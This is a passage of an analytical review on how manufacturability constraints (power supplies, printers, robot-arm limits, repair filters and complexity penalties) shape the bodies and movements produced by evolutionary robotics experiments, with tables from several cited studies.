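Angus and colleagues list several combinations that stay within the limit. In one, the first joint may draw 1 ampere and the second 0.5. The first cable then carries 1.5 amperes and loses 1.5 volts. The second carries 0.5 amperes and loses 0.5 volts, for a total loss of 2 volts. If the two joints swapped limits, the total loss would be 2.5 volts and the outer joint might fail.

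A third joint's current would pass through three cables, so it would count three times toward the voltage drop. The team had fitted each joint with a programmable current limiter, whose lowest setting is about 0.33 amperes. At that setting, three joints would cause a drop of about 2 volts, just within the allowable drop, and four would cause a drop of 3.3 volts. But three joints would share only 1 ampere, and Angus and colleagues say that even a two-jointed limb needs more than that to support the robot. The team therefore limited limbs to two joints.

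This rules out snake-like bodies, which evolution often favours. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2022) cites an earlier study of modular robots in which selection strongly favoured a single long limb. In the 2022 experiments, however, robots that learned during their lifetimes evolved more limbs. How much a project loses by excluding snake-like bodies may therefore depend on whether its robots can learn.

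The two-joint limit also depended on choices the team came to regret. The robots used a 6-volt nickel-metal hydride battery because the team hoped the robots would one day recharge themselves unattended, which would have been harder to do safely with lithium batteries. The electronics raised the supply to 7.2 volts for the cables. Angus and colleagues now think 12 or 24 volts would probably have been better, because the same power would need less current, so less voltage would be lost in the cables.

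### The flood of ring-shaped robots

The genotype was a CPPN, the kind of network Cheney and colleagues used for their soft robots. For each lattice position, it determined whether to place plastic and whether to attach an organ. The decoding program also gave every skeleton a ring-shaped base around the head, so that there was always somewhere to attach the organs.

Evolution then produced many flat, ring-shaped robots that varied only slightly around the base. The printer allowed tall structures, but these are of little use to a robot on the ground. A different shape at floor level could have helped, but the only room for it was the narrow margin around the head. Angus and colleagues conclude that the hardware allowed evolution to vary the wrong features.

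They also acknowledge that the ring rule contributed to the result. The rule was set in software, and a different rule might have produced fewer rings on the same printer. Nobody ran that comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the sameness came from the hardware.

Angus and colleagues call their account of how the hardware affected evolution "qualitative observations". They do not count the ring-shaped robots or compare them with robots evolved under looser rules. They nevertheless state in their summary that the constraints greatly reduced evolution's ability to produce effective adaptations. They worked with the system for years and their judgement is plausible, but they did not measure the effect.

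### Discarding unbuildable designs or repairing them

The project's encoding could describe many robots that its factory could not make. In *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (2019), Hale, Buchanan and colleagues give examples that evolved when nothing excluded such designs. One robot had more organs than the team had in stock, and another was too big for the printer. A third had organs that occupied the same space, and it scored well because of a bug in the simulator.

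The simplest response is a filter that gives every unbuildable robot a score of zero. *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) defends filtering on practical grounds. Nature produces vast numbers of organisms that die before they reproduce, but a robotics project can't waste robots this way.

However, a filter used during evolution also rules out any descendants an unbuildable robot might have had. Suppose design A could become a much better design C through two mutations, but the first produces design B, which has a clip the robot arm cannot reach. B scores zero and leaves no offspring, so this route to C is closed. According to Angus and colleagues, so many lineages ended this way that the few survivors took over the population. Hale and colleagues had suggested keeping unbuildable robots in the population with a low score, so that evolution could pass through them, as it could with Cellucci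 and colleagues' wire robots.

Repair avoids cutting off lineages because it alters the body until the factory can make it. But it leaves the genotype unchanged, which weakens the link between genotype and body. In a simplified example, a gene sets the angle of a wheel, and the repair program deletes any wheel that points too far down. While the angle is beyond the limit, small mutations to the gene don't change the body, until one brings the angle within the limit and a whole wheel appears. Selection works best when small changes to the genotype make small changes to the robot, especially once it has found a good design that needs only fine adjustment.

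Repair can cause sudden changes, and so can a rich range of possible bodies. Le Goff, Buchanan Berumen and Hart (2023) note in *Morpho-evolution with learning using a controller archive as an inheritance mechanism* that offspring can look very different from both parents when the range is rich.

*Evolution of Diverse, Manufacturable Robot Body Plans* (2020), an earlier paper from the project, reports some of the missing numbers. Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues used novelty search, which rewards a body for differing from earlier ones, regardless of how well it performs. Their repair program deleted any organ that overlapped another part, pointed downwards or was out of the robot arm's reach. They ran each method 15 times, with 20,000 robots per run, and counted how many different robots the factory could make. They also counted how many of those had at least one wheel and one sensor, which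 they considered the minimum for a useful robot.

| Method | Different robots per run | Manufacturable | Manufacturable, with a wheel and a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random genotypes | 14,551 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Novelty search without repair | 9,827 | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Novelty search, repair during evolution | 9,704 | 56.3% | 3.5% |
| Novelty search, repair afterwards | 9,917 | 52.1% | 2.2% |

Repair during evolution made five times as many designs manufacturable but only doubled the share that could be useful, probably because it removed parts and left many robots without their wheels or sensors. It produced about 340 potentially useful robots per run, hardly more than the roughly 320 found among random genotypes.

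Buchanan and colleagues also report that the robots were most diverse when the search had no constraints and less diverse with repair. This supports part of what Angus and colleagues observed. But novelty search does not select for performance, so the experiment does not show whether the lost variety included any robots that performed well.

### Five hundred robots glued together by a robot arm

In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) provide the best evidence on how constraints affect variety. They used no simulator to score their robots. A robot arm built walking robots from two kinds of cube. The active cubes are 6 cm wide and contain a battery and a motor that turns one face. The passive cubes are 3 cm blocks of wood. The arm joined the cubes with hot glue, then carried each robot to a test area, where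 a camera measured how far it moved.

Each genotype was a list of building instructions. Following one gene, the arm rotated the unfinished robot, picked up a cube, turned it and glued it on top. Five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, produced 500 robots.

About 96 per cent of construction attempts succeeded. Angus and colleagues cite this figure as the share of robots that were feasible, and credit the encoding. But the program had already checked whether each new genotype was likely to be buildable, and discarded those that were not. About 19 per cent of random mutations of one-cube robots failed these checks, compared with about 55 per cent for three-cube robots. When a mutation failed, the program drew another, so the parent kept its chance to reproduce, but the checks still made large robots harder to change than small ones.

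Four properties of the robot arm limited what it could build:

1. Its gripper could hold at most 550 g, which allows three active cubes.
2. It could build only within a space 30 cm wide, deep and high.
3. The unfinished robot had to stand up by itself after every step.
4. The arm could add a cube only to the topmost part, because the gripper might otherwise hit the robot.

To measure variety, Brodbeck and colleagues sorted the robots into types by their number of cubes and how compact they were. They then calculated

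effective number of types = e^H, where H = −(sum over types of p × ln p)

and p is the share of robots that belong to a type. If eight types are equally common, the result is 8. If one type makes up 90 per cent of the robots and another the remaining 10 per cent, the result is only about 1.4.

They applied this measure to 1.25 million random genotypes with different sets of constraints, and to the robots they built. They also sorted these robots by how they moved.

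| | All four constraints | Without the stability constraint | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body types, random genotypes | 8.9 | 23.2 | 35.6 |
| Body types, built robots | 4.0 to 7.7 | 10.5 | – |
| Ways of moving, built robots | 3.2 to 8.4 | 6.3 | – |

Only the constraints changed in the first row's comparison, so the difference can be attributed to them. Together they reduced the variety of bodies to a quarter of its unconstrained level, and removing the stability constraint alone restored a large part of it. The arm's limits favoured compact robots of one or two cubes.

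The effect of the constraints on variety is harder to judge from the built robots. Four experiments applied all the constraints. In the fifth, a person held up unfinished robots that would have fallen over, and the variety of bodies rose to 10.5 types. However, three other changes in the fifth experiment could each have affected variety: it started from robots that had done well before, added and removed cubes more often, and kept only one robot unchanged in each generation instead of a larger elite.

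More kinds of body did not clearly lead to more ways of moving, or to much more speed. The greatest variety of movement (8.4) occurred in one of the fully constrained experiments. The fifth experiment, which dropped the stability constraint, is easiest to compare with the fourth, which kept all the constraints and used the same kind of soft floor. Over ten generations, the average speed of the best three robots rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second in the fourth experiment and from 5.0 to 7.2 in the fifth. The robots in the fifth experiment finished only 7 per cent faster, although they had started much faster.

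Brodbeck and colleagues argue that greater variety helps evolution avoid getting stuck on mediocre designs. Their results are consistent with this, since one body type took over in each of the constrained experiments, while the fifth experiment was still producing new successful bodies in its last generation. Ten generations may have been too few for the advantage to appear in the robots' speeds.

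### Putting a price on parts

A project can also penalize complicated bodies instead of forbidding them. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their method uses reinforcement learning for both the body and the controller, and each change to the body takes account of how the controller is likely to adapt. In one experiment with a simulated crawling robot, they subtracted a manufacturability penalty from the score used to design the body. The penalty grew with the number of body parts and the total mass.

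| Weight of the penalty | Performance score | Body parts | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,048 | 16.4 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 7,893 | 13.7 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 6,825 | 8.3 | 0.94 |

The strongest penalty halved the number of parts and reduced performance by 38 per cent. An older method, BodyGen, lost 41 per cent under the same penalty. The simplified bodies had shorter limbs, fewer branches and more of their mass near the centre.

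The lighter penalty removed 17 per cent of the parts and reduced performance by 29 per cent. Increasing the penalty tenfold removed 40 per cent of the remaining parts but reduced the remaining performance by only 14 per cent. If performance depended mainly on the number of parts, the larger cut should have reduced it more, so the penalty may have disrupted the evolutionary search itself.

Dai and colleagues found similar evidence in two sets of simpler, two-dimensional tasks, where they allowed at most one, two or three segments to branch from each segment. Final performance was similar in all three cases. A strict limit on complexity therefore reduced performance little in these tasks, but they differ too much from the crawling task to show that limits are better than penalties.

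Limiting motor strength reduced performance much more. Dai and colleagues set a maximum torque of 50 newton metres at each joint and penalised designs that exceeded it. With the heavier of two penalties, performance fell to 3,133, or 72 per cent below the original score. But if no motor that fits the body can deliver more than 50 newton metres, a real robot could never have achieved most of the lost performance. Simulated scores can overstate how much performance a constraint takes away, because the unrestricted design is scored on things that no robot could do.

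Dai and colleagues did not build these robots, and having fewer parts and less mass does not guarantee that a body can be built. A light robot with eight parts might still have no room for a battery. The experiment measures what simpler bodies give up in one simulator, which is related to what buildable bodies would give up but not the same.

### Which ways of moving disappear, and why

The experiments above measured losses in variety and in simulated performance. None of them compared robots evolved with and without a rule to measure the loss of a particular way of moving that the rule excludes. The main examples of lost movements are inferred from the rules, and in each case people have built another robot that moves in the excluded way.

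| Lost way of moving | What excludes it | A built robot that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping | Golem's quasi-static simulator | Yu and colleagues' modular robots |
| Moving like a snake | The power supply of the Autonomous Robot Evolution project | Some of the EMERGE robots |
| Pushing or gripping with the underside | The same project's printer and its way of inserting the head | Golem's tetrahedron, which pushes a central bar against the ground |
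| Contracting below resting size | Silicone cubes that buckle when someone draws the air out | The organisms made from frog heart tissue |

Jumping is the most certain loss, but Golem's simulator caused it, not the printable parts. Robots in other simulators jump readily. Dai and colleagues' robots made long, high jumps when they had to climb tall stairs. In *Morphological Evolution*, a study of simulated robots made of jointed spheres, a robot with only two spheres moved by flexing its joint, rotating and "bouncing away". It scored 360, while a long robot with many segments scored 132. Nobody built the two-sphere robot, so its bounce could be a physics exploit, like the collisions that threw Sims's creatures into the air. If so, a rule that excluded the bounce would not have removed an ability that a real robot could have.

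Some rules against exploits can also prevent real jumps. Dai and colleagues normally stopped a crawling trial if the robot's body rose above a certain height, to discourage unrealistically tall designs. They removed this limit for the stairs, where it would also have ended the trial of any robot that jumped high enough.

The hardware limits the snake-like bodies to two joints, but what they lose as a result is a guess, since a long limb might have been no better than wheels in the project's arena. Angus and colleagues also have good reasons to consider the underside one of the most useful places for variation, but this is uncertain too because they had no robots with shaped undersides to compare.

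Kriegman and colleagues did not test a second set of robots with silicone cubes that could contract, so how much the robots lost by being unable to contract is also unknown. Contraction might have allowed better gaits, or it might have added another movement that the simulator predicted badly.

The last column of the table suggests that each lost movement is due to a particular battery, printer, material or simulator, and that the need to be buildable does not by itself rule out any movement. An individual project still has to choose one set of parts and give up the movements those parts can't make. Changing parts can also add new constraints. For example, a team that replaced its silicone cubes with frog tissue to regain contraction would have to keep the tissue in a dish of water.

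### Unplanned behaviour that survived

Restricted bodies still produced behaviour that nobody had designed. Angus and colleagues describe one robot with a wedge of printed plastic on its body. When the robot runs into the corner of an obstacle, the wedge nudges it round, so it does not need to sense the obstacle or steer away. A kit of standard modules would probably not have allowed this solution, because it depends on a freely shaped piece of plastic.

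Another robot has two wheels on one side and four caster balls on the other. The caster balls catch in the gaps between the floor tiles, so the robot travels in a straight line rather than in the circles we would expect of a robot driven from one side. A third robot has one wheel on each side and tips over to the left or the right. It moves best when it leans to the left, and if it tips to the right, hitting a gap between tiles tends to tip it back.

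In these robots, evolution still used parts in ways their designers had not intended. However, Angus and colleagues call such cases rare and report no scores for them. The two robots that use the gaps also depend on one particular floor. If the gaps are real, their behaviour is not a physics exploit, but it would probably disappear on a smooth surface.

The wedge is more promising because many environments have obstacles with corners. It also fits Angus and colleagues' advice that future projects should decide which kinds of variation matter for the task before designing the hardware. For a robot that moves on the ground, they would want more freedom at floor level, even if that meant less freedom in height. They think Faíña and colleagues' modules already show the benefit of this approach, because Faíña's team analysed the movements different tasks require before choosing which modules to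 make.
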